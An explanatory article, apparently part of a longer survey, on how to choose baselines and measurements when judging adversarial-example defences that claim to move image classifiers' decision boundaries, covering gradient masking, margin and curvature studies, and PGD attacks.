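# Choosing baselines for adversarial-example defences that move decision boundaries

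## What it means for a defence to move a decision boundary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer for it. In the standard example, a program correctly labels a photograph as a horse, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the program then labels it as a ship. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, credit the groups of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy with discovering this weakness independently.

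Researchers have since proposed many defences. They claim that some of these move or reshape the decision boundary, the surface where the program switches from one answer to another, so that a small change to the input no longer crosses it. Testing such a claim requires a measurement and a comparison, and people have often got both wrong.

### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the largest logit. During training, the softmax function usually turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as the network's confidence in each class. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class.

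Two classes meet where their logits tie. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the decision boundary between classes i and j in just this way, as the set of inputs x with f_i(x) = f_j(x). (Where a third class scores higher than both, the tie makes no difference to the answer.)

A simple classifier illustrates distance to the boundary. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1. It answers A when s is positive and B when s is negative, so its boundary is the straight line where s = 0. At the point x = (0.5, 0.5), the score is 2.5 and the answer is A. An attacker must lower the score by more than 2.5 to get the answer B, and the size of the change to x that this requires depends on how one measures it.

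The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under this norm, the attacker lowers the score fastest by moving directly against the weights (3, 4), which lowers it by √(9 + 16) = 5 per unit of length. The boundary is therefore 2.5/5 = 0.5 away, at the point (0.2, 0.1). The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Under this norm, the attacker can lower both numbers by the full amount, so each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7 and the boundary is only 2.5/7 ≈ 0.36 away. Deep networks have no known formula like this for the distance, but a successful attack gives an upper bound on it and a proof gives a lower bound.

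The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. The point x is safe under an l-infinity budget of 0.3 but not under one of 0.4, which lets the attacker reach (0.1, 0.1), where the score is −0.3. It is safe under an l2 budget of 0.4, so a budget means little without its norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, counts an altered input as a valid adversarial example if it lies within ε of a natural input under the stated distance measure and the model misclassifies it. This restriction is based on the assumption that such small changes do not alter what the picture shows.

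The same guidelines assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the model, its parameters and how the defence works. This follows an old rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy, ideally, as the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly and keeps that label for every change within the budget. The two figures are equal when the budget is zero. The ideal figure is usually infeasible to compute for a large network, so papers use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack. This can only overestimate the ideal figure, since a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist.

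### The usual setting: 8/255 on CIFAR-10

Much of the evidence about these defences comes from one dataset and one budget. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers. The usual budget allows the attacker to shift each of these numbers by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which is an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 when the scale runs from 0 to 1. (An attacker who uses the full allowance everywhere makes a change of l2 length 1.74, which is another reason for always naming the norm.)

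Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this budget of 8/255 for a network that reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under their strongest direct attack. Later papers had to keep the same budget to compare their results with those figures. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then built a public leaderboard of more than 120 models evaluated on a small set of fixed tasks, which gave researchers another reason to keep it. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training, still uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work did, and drops to 3/255 only for greyscale tissue images, where larger changes might distort the picture too much.

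Apart from convention, there are two reasons to think 8/255 is a sensible budget. First, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at 8/255 look much like the originals, whereas some attacked at 16/255 look partly modified. Second, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 picture to the nearest training picture of a different class and never found less than 0.21, so regions of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) around two such pictures stay well apart. The paper proves that whenever classes are separated in this way, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within the budget, though the theorem gives no method for training one.

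Even people probably could not reach 100% accuracy at this setting, though. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network to 73.71% robust accuracy, then had three people and the language model GPT-4 try to label the 2,629 attacked pictures it got wrong. The team judged 727 of these invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly or had come to show another one. If people would have labelled every picture the network got right correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%. The three people were all members of the research team, so the exact figure deserves some caution. This result is consistent with the 0.21 separation, because a picture can stop looking like a horse long before it coincides with any particular ship in the dataset. It suggests reading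 a score in the seventies against a ceiling of roughly 90%, at least for very robust networks.

### Which defences alter the boundary

Moving a boundary is easy if only one input matters. Changing the constant in the small classifier from −1 to −0.5 raises the score at x from 2.5 to 3, which increases its l2 distance from the boundary from 0.5 to 0.6. But if the point (0, 0) belongs to class B, the same change reduces its distance from 0.2 to 0.1. Shifting a straight line away from one class moves it closer to the other. A defence therefore has to help over the whole test set, and usually it has to bend the boundary as well as shift it. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of points that a straight line separates easily. Once a square of allowed perturbations surrounds each point, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more complicated curve separates the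 squares by class.

The main families of boundary-altering defence are these:

- Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed inputs.
- Margin and curvature penalties add a term to the training loss that rewards distance from the boundary or discourages sharp bends in the loss around the training inputs.
- Changed output layers or activations replace part of the network, often the last step from features to class scores, with a function that produces boundaries of a different shape.
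- Ensembles combine the outputs of several classifiers, so that an attacker faces the boundary of the combination.
- Smoothing with noise classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which also yields a guarantee that holds with high probability.
- Networks with bounded sensitivity limit how fast any change of input can change the scores, so that a large gap between scores guarantees a certain distance to the boundary.

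Two other kinds of defence, detection and purification, leave the classifier's boundary where it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) separates robust training from detection, which rejects suspicious inputs, and from purification, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, the cleaned image goes to an existing classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats closeness to the boundary as a warning sign, because an attacker with a small budget can push an input only just across it.

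The division is not perfectly sharp, because a cleaning step and a classifier together form one function of the raw picture, with its own boundary that a white-box attacker can search for. The difference still matters for choosing a baseline, because researchers can usually switch off a cleaning step and test the same classifier without it. If the defence works through training, they have to train a second network for comparison, and unless they take care, it will differ from the first in much more than the defence.

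### A boundary that stays where it was

Multiplying every score of the small classifier by 1,000 gives a new score of 3,000x₁ + 4,000x₂ − 1,000. It is zero on exactly the same line as before, so every input keeps its answer, and the distances from x are still 0.5 and about 0.36. But the score at x rises from 2.5 to 2,500. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls the gap between scores the logit margin and the distance to the boundary the input margin. Only the input margin measures how much change the classifier tolerates.

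The confusion is easy to make in ordinary training because larger logit gaps lower the cross-entropy loss whether or not any boundary moves. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026), which trains a classifier with a margin penalty, divides the logit gap between two classes by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, which cancels any rescaling. In the small classifier, this is the division by 5.

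The multiplication does change how attacks behave. A typical attack follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. If we treat the score as the logit of class A and fix the logit of B at zero, the loss at x is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient is −(3, 4)/(1 + e^s). With s = 2.5, the gradient is about (−0.23, −0.30). Both components are negative, so an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.4 lowers both inputs to reach (0.1, 0.1), which the model classifies as B.

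After the multiplication the gradient is −(3,000, 4,000)/(1 + e^2500). In exact arithmetic it still points the same way, but its size is below 10^(−1000). The smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10^(−45), so the computer stores zero. An attack that starts at x and follows this gradient never moves. The evaluator records x as robust at a budget of 0.4, although (0.1, 0.1) is still an adversarial example.

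This is gradient masking, in which the gradients stop guiding the attack but the adversarial examples stay where they were. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, illustrates the difference with a point for the input, an arrow for the attack's direction and a decision boundary. In a truly robust model the boundary lies further from the point, whereas in a masked model only the arrow has changed. Masking can also occur without vanishing gradients. Gomes plots networks whose loss rises steeply right beside an input and then falls again, which sends a one-step attack in a useless direction.

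Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, is a real example of masking by large logits. It divided the logits by a constant called the temperature during training, but not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rebuilt it at a temperature of 100. The average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, the gradients rounded to zero, and the older attacks failed. In the original tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, attack success had fallen from 91% to 0.5% as the temperature rose from 1 to 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time. The average l2 change they needed on MNIST was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without it, so the boundary may have moved slightly, but much less than the drop to 0.5% had suggested.

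Dividing a model's logits by a constant can be enough to make a failing attack work, even though it changes none of the model's decisions, as Croce and Hein noted in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), they took a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate and divided its logits by constants of up to 1,000. A standard attack then started working, and the measured robustness fell.

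Testing with very large budgets sometimes exposes masking too. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by half the scale can turn any picture uniform grey, leaving a classifier no better than guessing. One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget for a defence built from several classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that the attack had failed, and suspected numerically unstable code was the cause.

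### Why a robust accuracy needs a baseline

If a paper reports that its new defence keeps 40% accuracy under attack at 8/255, that figure alone does not show whether the defence is good. Gomes ran the same tests on a range of CIFAR-10 networks, and some of the results, in per cent, show why. The one-step attack follows the gradient once, and AutoAttack is a fixed set of four stronger attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
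|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradients (strongest setting) | 63.5 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 77.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with a multi-step attack at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarially trained network published by Gowal and colleagues in 2020 | 88.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |

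Under the one-step attack, a score of 40% is slightly worse than no defence. Under AutoAttack, where the undefended network scores zero, it would be a real gain. It would be 12.5 points above the plain adversarially trained network but more than 20 points below the stronger one. Whether it is "better than adversarial training" therefore depends on which adversarially trained network it is compared with. All the figures in the table are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images. Gaps of a few points between rows therefore mean little, though the large gaps are reliable enough.

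Testing an undefended network shows how much of a score doesn't depend on the defence, and it also checks the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise attacking a similar model without the defence and checking that the attack succeeds there. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary, undefended networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. On one of their datasets, a ResNet-20 gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested, because its confidence had rounded to 1. Standard attacks failed, so the network looked robust. If someone had added a defence to this network and run only those attacks, they could have credited the defence with apparent robustness that came from rounding.

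The comparison can also settle whether a defence improves security. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) tested the repaired attack on a distilled network and a standard one, and found that the distilled network was no more secure.

Comparing a defence with an adversarially trained network is a more demanding test, because it shows whether the defence improves on existing methods. Adversarial training is a suitable baseline because it has held up well against attacks. In 2020, when stronger attacks had broken most other defences, Croce and Hein described it as one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. However, it reduces clean accuracy. In the table, the plain version has 66.0% clean accuracy against 97.5% for the undefended network, so a fair comparison has to report clean and robust accuracy for every model. Ideally the comparison network is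 also a matched baseline, with the same architecture, training data, amount of compute and perturbation budget as the defence, but without the one change under test. Otherwise, a higher score may come from a larger network or more data.

To assess a claim that a defence has moved the decision boundary, a reader needs to know what the defence was compared with, above all which adversarially trained networks. The reader also needs to know how robustness was measured, since an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary, and a proof may guarantee much less robustness than the network has. Finally, the reader has to judge whether the result supports the claim, because a defence can score well when the boundary moved, when the attack missed adversarial examples that exist, or when the network would have scored as well without the defence.

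## Measurements of where the boundary lies

The most direct way to check a defence that moves the decision boundary is to measure where the boundary lies with and without the defence. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues did this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) while studying why adversarial examples transfer, that is, why an input altered to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task.

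Mapping a whole boundary in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit is intractable, so the team measured along straight lines. From each test image they chose three directions: towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an adversarial example computed for the model, and towards a random input that the model assigns to another class. They moved along each line in steps of 0.05 until the model's predicted class changed, and took the l2 length travelled as the distance to the boundary in that direction. They repeated this along the same line for a second model and called the difference between the two lengths the inter-boundary distance.

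On average, the boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, even ones as different as logistic regression and a neural network, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. In the adversarial direction, this distance averaged 0.63, compared with 0.32 when both networks were undefended. But the undefended network's boundary was on average only 1.64 from the input, so an attack aimed at that network needed to move the input only about 2.27 to cross both boundaries. The attack made changes of length 5, equivalent to shifting every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it usually went well past both. They concluded that adversarial training had left the boundary in roughly the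 same place and that its apparent success against direct attacks came from gradient masking.

The figure of 0.63 is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the boundary moved away from the image or towards it. It was measured along the worst direction for the undefended network, and the defended network's boundary may be much nearer in some other direction. The adversarial training that the paper cites is older than the multi-step kind Mądry and colleagues introduced, so the result does not carry over to the networks now used as baselines.

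### Distance, curvature, thickness and pieces

Later studies describe the boundary in four main ways. The simplest is the distance from an input to the boundary in the worst direction, which is the input margin of the previous section. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) calls this the margin and counts it as zero for an input that the classifier already gets wrong.

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compute it for the loss as a function of the pixels. They take the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the amount of bending in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions for a CIFAR-10 picture. This describes the loss around the picture and not the boundary itself, but they prove a link between the two. Let c be the amount by which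 the loss must rise before the answer changes, g the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue. If the loss is close to quadratic near the picture, the l2 distance to the boundary is at least

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = g = 1, this bound approaches 1 as ν goes to zero. It is 0.5 at ν = 4 and 1/3 at ν = 12. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and slope at a picture while one has a much closer boundary, because its loss bends upwards on the way there.

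*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) introduces boundary thickness, which measures the width of the zone around the boundary where the classifier is unsure. For each line segment between two randomly chosen inputs, the method measures the length over which the difference between two class probabilities stays between two set values. The thickness is the average over many segments. The paper argues that a thin boundary fits easily into the narrow space between two classes but is easier to attack.

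Thickness depends on confidence as well as position. In the small classifier from the previous section, the difference in probability between A and B rises from 0 to 0.75 as the score rises from 0 to about 1.95, which takes a distance of 1.95/5 ≈ 0.39 perpendicular to the boundary. Multiplying the score by 1,000 cuts this distance to 0.00039 without moving the boundary. A defence that thickens the boundary may only have made the network less confident, so crediting the thickness itself requires a comparison with a network of similar confidence.

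The fourth measure is the number of flat pieces that make up the boundary. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both the scores and the boundary of such a network are made of flat pieces. The small classifier's boundary has one piece.

### Training for a flatter or more distant boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, trained it further on adversarial examples, and compared its curvature at 100 test images before and after. The curvature fell sharply, and slices through the input space showed that the boundary had become flatter and farther away.

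Training for flatness alone, with a penalty called CURE, tests whether flatness causes robustness or only accompanies it. CURE penalises the squared difference between the gradient of the loss at a picture and the gradient a short step away, in a direction that tends to raise the loss. The network never has to classify an attacked picture during training, yet its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, which is good evidence that flatness causes some of the robustness.

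"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" describes the robustness of its method, CURE, as "on par with adversarial training" in the abstract and as slightly worse later on. In its results, CURE's accuracy under attack is 7.4 points lower than adversarial training's on ResNet-18 and 4.4 points lower on a wider network. The adversarial-training figures come from Mądry and colleagues, not from networks trained for the comparison. CURE started from an already trained network and needed 20 further passes through the data at two gradient computations per step, against about ten per step for adversarial training from scratch. The baseline therefore differed in compute, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the curvature penalty from that of the training schedule. In Gomes's later tests, CURE did slightly better than plain adversarial training, but the tests used too few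 images to show which method is better.

Ding and colleagues studied the margin, which is the distance from a picture to the decision boundary. Adversarial training uses one budget for every picture. They show that if this budget is smaller than a picture's current margin, lowering the loss at that budget raises a lower bound on the margin, but if the budget is larger, it raises only an upper bound and the margin may shrink. Their max-margin adversarial training (MMA) searches for the nearest point to each picture at which the network's answer changes, and lowers the loss there. They prove that this increases the margin if the search finds the nearest point, which no practical attack can guarantee.

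The margins of 500 training pictures were measured with a 1,000-step l2 attack. At the end of training, 37.8% of the pictures had margins below 0.05 in an adversarially trained network, compared with 20.4% in an MMA network. MMA had moved the boundary away from many pictures that adversarial training left with small margins.

This made little difference at the usual budget. The table below gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy on clean images and for stability under attack. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back within the budget. The CURE rows use one 20-step attack and the MMA rows use a much larger set, so results can be safely compared only within a row.

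| Defence | Clean | Robust | Baseline | Clean | Robust | Gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 81.2 | 36.3 | Adversarial training | 79.4 | 43.7 | −7.4 |
| CURE, WideResNet | 83.1 | 41.4 | Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 | −4.4 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 47.2 | Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.1 | 46.5 | +0.7 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 47.2 | TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | −5.7 |

MMA did better at larger budgets. At 16/255, it kept 18.9% robust accuracy, against 12.3% for the network trained at 8/255 and 18.2% for TRADES. A network trained at 16/255 reached 22.7%, but its clean accuracy was only 68.9%. MMA's advantage is therefore balance across budgets, as the MMA paper claims. MMA would look no better than the baseline if compared only with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, and worse if compared only with TRADES.

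The same experiments show how a poorly trained baseline can make a new defence look better than it is. Adversarial training at 24/255 failed, leaving a network with 10.9% clean accuracy, about as good as guessing among ten classes. Raising the budget gradually over the first 50 passes through the data made training at 24/255 work, and the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

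*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) builds on the fact that a training step can move the boundary away from one image and towards another. Its method, DyART, finds the closest boundary points with a version of Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and prioritises the smallest margins. The baselines were standard adversarial training, TRADES, MMA, and two methods that weight some training images more than others, GAIRAT and MAIL. On CIFAR-10, DyART had the best robust accuracy at three of the five perturbation budgets tested.

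Three of DyART's five baselines have since turned out to be weak. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, collected AutoAttack results for small residual networks on CIFAR-10, mostly from earlier papers. MMA scored 37.2%, GAIRAT 37.7% and MAIL 39.6%. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 reached 46.7% with plain adversarial training and 47.6% with TRADES. The networks and training recipes were not identical, but gaps of seven to ten points are large. DyART's stronger baselines were plain adversarial training and TRADES, the two oldest of the five.

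### Simpler or more complex?

Two studies seem to contradict each other about how adversarial training changes the boundary's shape. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, found that it reduces the number of pieces in the boundary. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, found that robust networks have more complex boundaries than ordinary ones.

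Piwek and colleagues developed an algorithm that counts the pieces of a decision boundary exactly. It is too slow for large networks, so they used small ones on artificial data with two input numbers. On a task with two interleaved spirals, the boundary had 377 pieces on average after ordinary training and 259 after adversarial training with a one-step attack. Adding random noise to the training inputs reduced the count almost as much, to 272. On an easier task with nine clusters of points, the count fell only from 43 to 36. In the spiral task, the ordinary networks sometimes missed the shape of the spiral and averaged 93.6% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the adversarially trained ones. Some of the extra pieces may therefore come from a poor fit rather than a lack of robustness. They also measured robustness against random noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack.

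Kienitz and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training picture, found its 3,072 nearest neighbours in another class, and computed the blend of those neighbours that lies closest to the picture. In 132 cases, the distance from the picture to the blend was less than half the smallest distance between any two training pictures of different classes. If a network gives such a blend the same label as the picture, no single flat piece of boundary can separate the picture's region from the neighbours, so the boundary has to bend around the blend.

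The team tested thirteen published robust networks, and ordinary networks with the same architectures, on these 132 blends. In the four pairs the paper reports in full, the robust networks kept the original label for 79% to 94% of the blends, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary networks. The team inferred from this that robust networks have more complex boundaries.

The two papers measure different things. One counts every piece of a boundary in the plane, and the other tests for a particular kind of bend at 132 places in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A network could make all of those bends and still have fewer pieces overall. The second test also comes close to measuring robustness, because a robust network keeps its label under small changes and all the blends lie close to the original picture. They are within an l2 distance of 1.375, less than the 1.74 that an attacker with the full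 8/255 budget can move the picture. Most of the blends were blurred pictures with no recognisable object, so it isn't obvious which label is right.

Both findings can be true. The simplest robust boundary may need more pieces than the simplest accurate one, as in Mądry and colleagues' drawing of points and squares. But ordinary training does not produce the simplest accurate boundary. On the spiral task, it produced many unnecessary pieces, and adversarial training removed some of them. We won't know whether the same happens in large image networks until there is a faster way to count the pieces. The lower curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 fits this account but does not settle the matter, since a boundary with few pieces can still have sharp corners. For now, a claim that a defence simplified the boundary or made it richer is not evidence of robustness.

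### How flatness can help an attacker

In a decision-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the labels the model returns, not its gradients or scores. Attackers usually find a point on the boundary, test many inputs close to it, and use the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. This works best where the boundary is nearly flat, because the estimate then holds over a wider area.

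Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether the flatter boundaries of adversarially trained networks help decision-based attackers. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet photographs. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed an average l2 change of 0.209 on the ordinary network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one. They call the ratio, about 17, the robustness gain. This gain was lower for every decision-based attack they tested, and lowest when the attacker could submit few inputs.

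A low ratio alone does not prove that flatness helped. A weak attack overestimates the distance to both boundaries, and the error may be proportionally greater on the ordinary network because its boundary is closer. Comparing two of the attacks gives better evidence. GeoDA explicitly assumes a nearly flat boundary, while HopSkipJump depends less on that assumption. The two did about equally well on the ordinary network, but on the robust one GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump for the same number of inputs. DeepFool, which treats the network as locally linear, also took fewer steps on the robust network, with a median of two compared with four on the ordinary one.

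Adversarial training still helped against every attack in the study, since the attacker always needed a larger change to fool the adversarially trained network than the ordinary one. But an evaluation using an attack unsuited to flat boundaries will overstate the benefit. This matters for CURE and similar defences, which are designed to flatten the surface.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) looks for geometric signs of robustness in a special network, where each internal unit switches on or off depending on which side of a flat surface, or hyperplane, the input lies. These surfaces are bent in an ordinary deep network, but here they are flat, so the distance from an input to each one has an exact formula. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset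 of clothing pictures, many of the hyperplanes lay farther from the data after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and attacks pushed fewer inputs across them. Disabling the units with the most distant hyperplanes removed much of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy and much of its clean accuracy.

This is a plausible account of how adversarial training works inside the network. However, the hyperplanes are not the decision boundary. An input can cross several of them and keep its label, so its distances to them do not measure the margin.

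In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. One function they tested was x/(1 + e^(−αx)), whose maximum second derivative is α/2. Robust accuracy peaked when this maximum was between about 4 and 10. At 7, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 54.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 51.4% for the same network trained the same way with ReLU. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.2% with ReLU to 87.2%.

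This comparison is close to a matched baseline, since only the activation differs. Its main weakness is that the team trained each setting once and picked the new activation's value after a wide search, while ReLU has no such value to tune. The pattern recurred with other training methods and a larger network, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. The study is indirect evidence about boundaries, because the mechanism Yu and colleagues propose is the curvature of the training loss with respect to the network's weights, not the input image, and they measured it on networks trained without attacks.

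Wang and colleagues tested an assumption behind much of the work on margins, that the images nearest the boundary matter most. During adversarial training at 8/255, they identified training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could flip with a budget of only 0.8/255. They then weakened or removed the perturbations of these images. Robust accuracy barely changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable choice of perturbation. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images instead seriously damaged robustness.

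This may explain why MMA's larger margins did so little for its score at 8/255. A picture with a margin of 0.8/255 needs ten times that margin to count as robust at this usual budget. Doubling the margins of such pictures changes the histogram of margins considerably without changing robust accuracy. A paper that reports an increase in average margin should therefore also report how many pictures' margins rose past the evaluation budget.

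Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path an attack takes can predict how robust a network is. Durgule trained one small network on Fashion-MNIST at an l-infinity budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2, then recorded the loss at each of 20 attack steps. The two loss curves were similar and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but at a budget of 0.2, one network had 8.4% robust accuracy and the other 68.2%. Durgule concluded that the smoothness or similarity of attack paths is a poor predictor of robustness, and that the number of steps before the network fails is a better one.

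The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. One would expect similar curves from networks that close. The experiment mainly shows that geometry measured at one budget does not predict robustness at a larger one. A second measurement supports the title better. At the first step of the attack, the less robust network had far more consistent gradient directions (a similarity of 0.76 against 0.20, where 1 means identical), although people often take consistent gradients as a good sign.

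### What a measurement of the boundary can establish

Geometry is most useful for explaining why a defence works. The CURE experiment is the best example because it deliberately changed the curvature, and robustness improved. The remaining robustness gap between CURE and adversarial training suggests that flatness is only part of the explanation, though the team acknowledges that badly chosen settings could also account for the gap. Geometric measurements can also show when a defence leaves the boundary unchanged. If the distance to the boundary is the same with and without the defence, a higher robustness score has some other cause.

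Measuring the distance to the boundary along chosen directions cannot establish that an input has no adversarial examples nearby, because the boundary may be closer in a direction no one tried. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.5 away from a CIFAR-10 image. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has only about 1/55 of its length perpendicular to the boundary, so a search along it would travel about 28 units before the label changed. Thousands of random searches could therefore miss the nearby boundary and suggest a much larger margin. Following gradients works far better than random search, but it still gives only an upper bound on the distance.

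## Evidence from attacks: how empirical robustness is measured

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

A second attack can lower this bound but never raise it. If the second attack succeeds on 300 images, 200 of which the first attack also succeeded on, the two attacks together succeed on 400 and the measured robust accuracy falls to 40%. The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image in this way. Reporting a separate average for each attack can lead to statements such as "defence A resists attack X better and defence B resists attack Y better", which don't establish whether A or B is more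 robust.

### Projected gradient descent

Most tests use some version of PGD. Under an l-infinity budget, it repeats the step

x_(k+1) = P(x_k + η × sign(∇L(x_k))).

Here L is a loss that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves by η. The projection P moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Under an l2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and P shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε.

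For example, an attack on the small classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, might start at the input (0.5, 0.5) with a budget of 0.4 and a step size of 0.1. After three steps the attack reaches (0.2, 0.2), where the score is 0.4 and the answer is still A. The fourth step reaches (0.1, 0.1), where the score is −0.3 and the answer is B. A fifth step would lead to (0, 0), outside the budget, and the projection would return it to (0.1, 0.1). With a step size of 0.01, twenty steps would reach only (0.3, 0.3), and the attack would miss the adversarial example at (0.1, 0.1).

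In a deep network, the gradient changes along the attack's path, so large steps can also fail by jumping over the region that contains adversarial examples. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD on several robust networks with seven different step sizes. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the value a better attack reached. They concluded that the number of steps, which papers often quote as a measure of an attack's strength, is misleading.

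PGD can also get stuck at a small local peak in the loss. The usual remedy is to restart it from several random points within the budget and keep the best result. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starting points.

The choice of loss matters as much. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when the network's confidence rounds to 1, as the first section showed. A common alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, subtracts the correct class's logit from the largest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Its gradient survives high confidence, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

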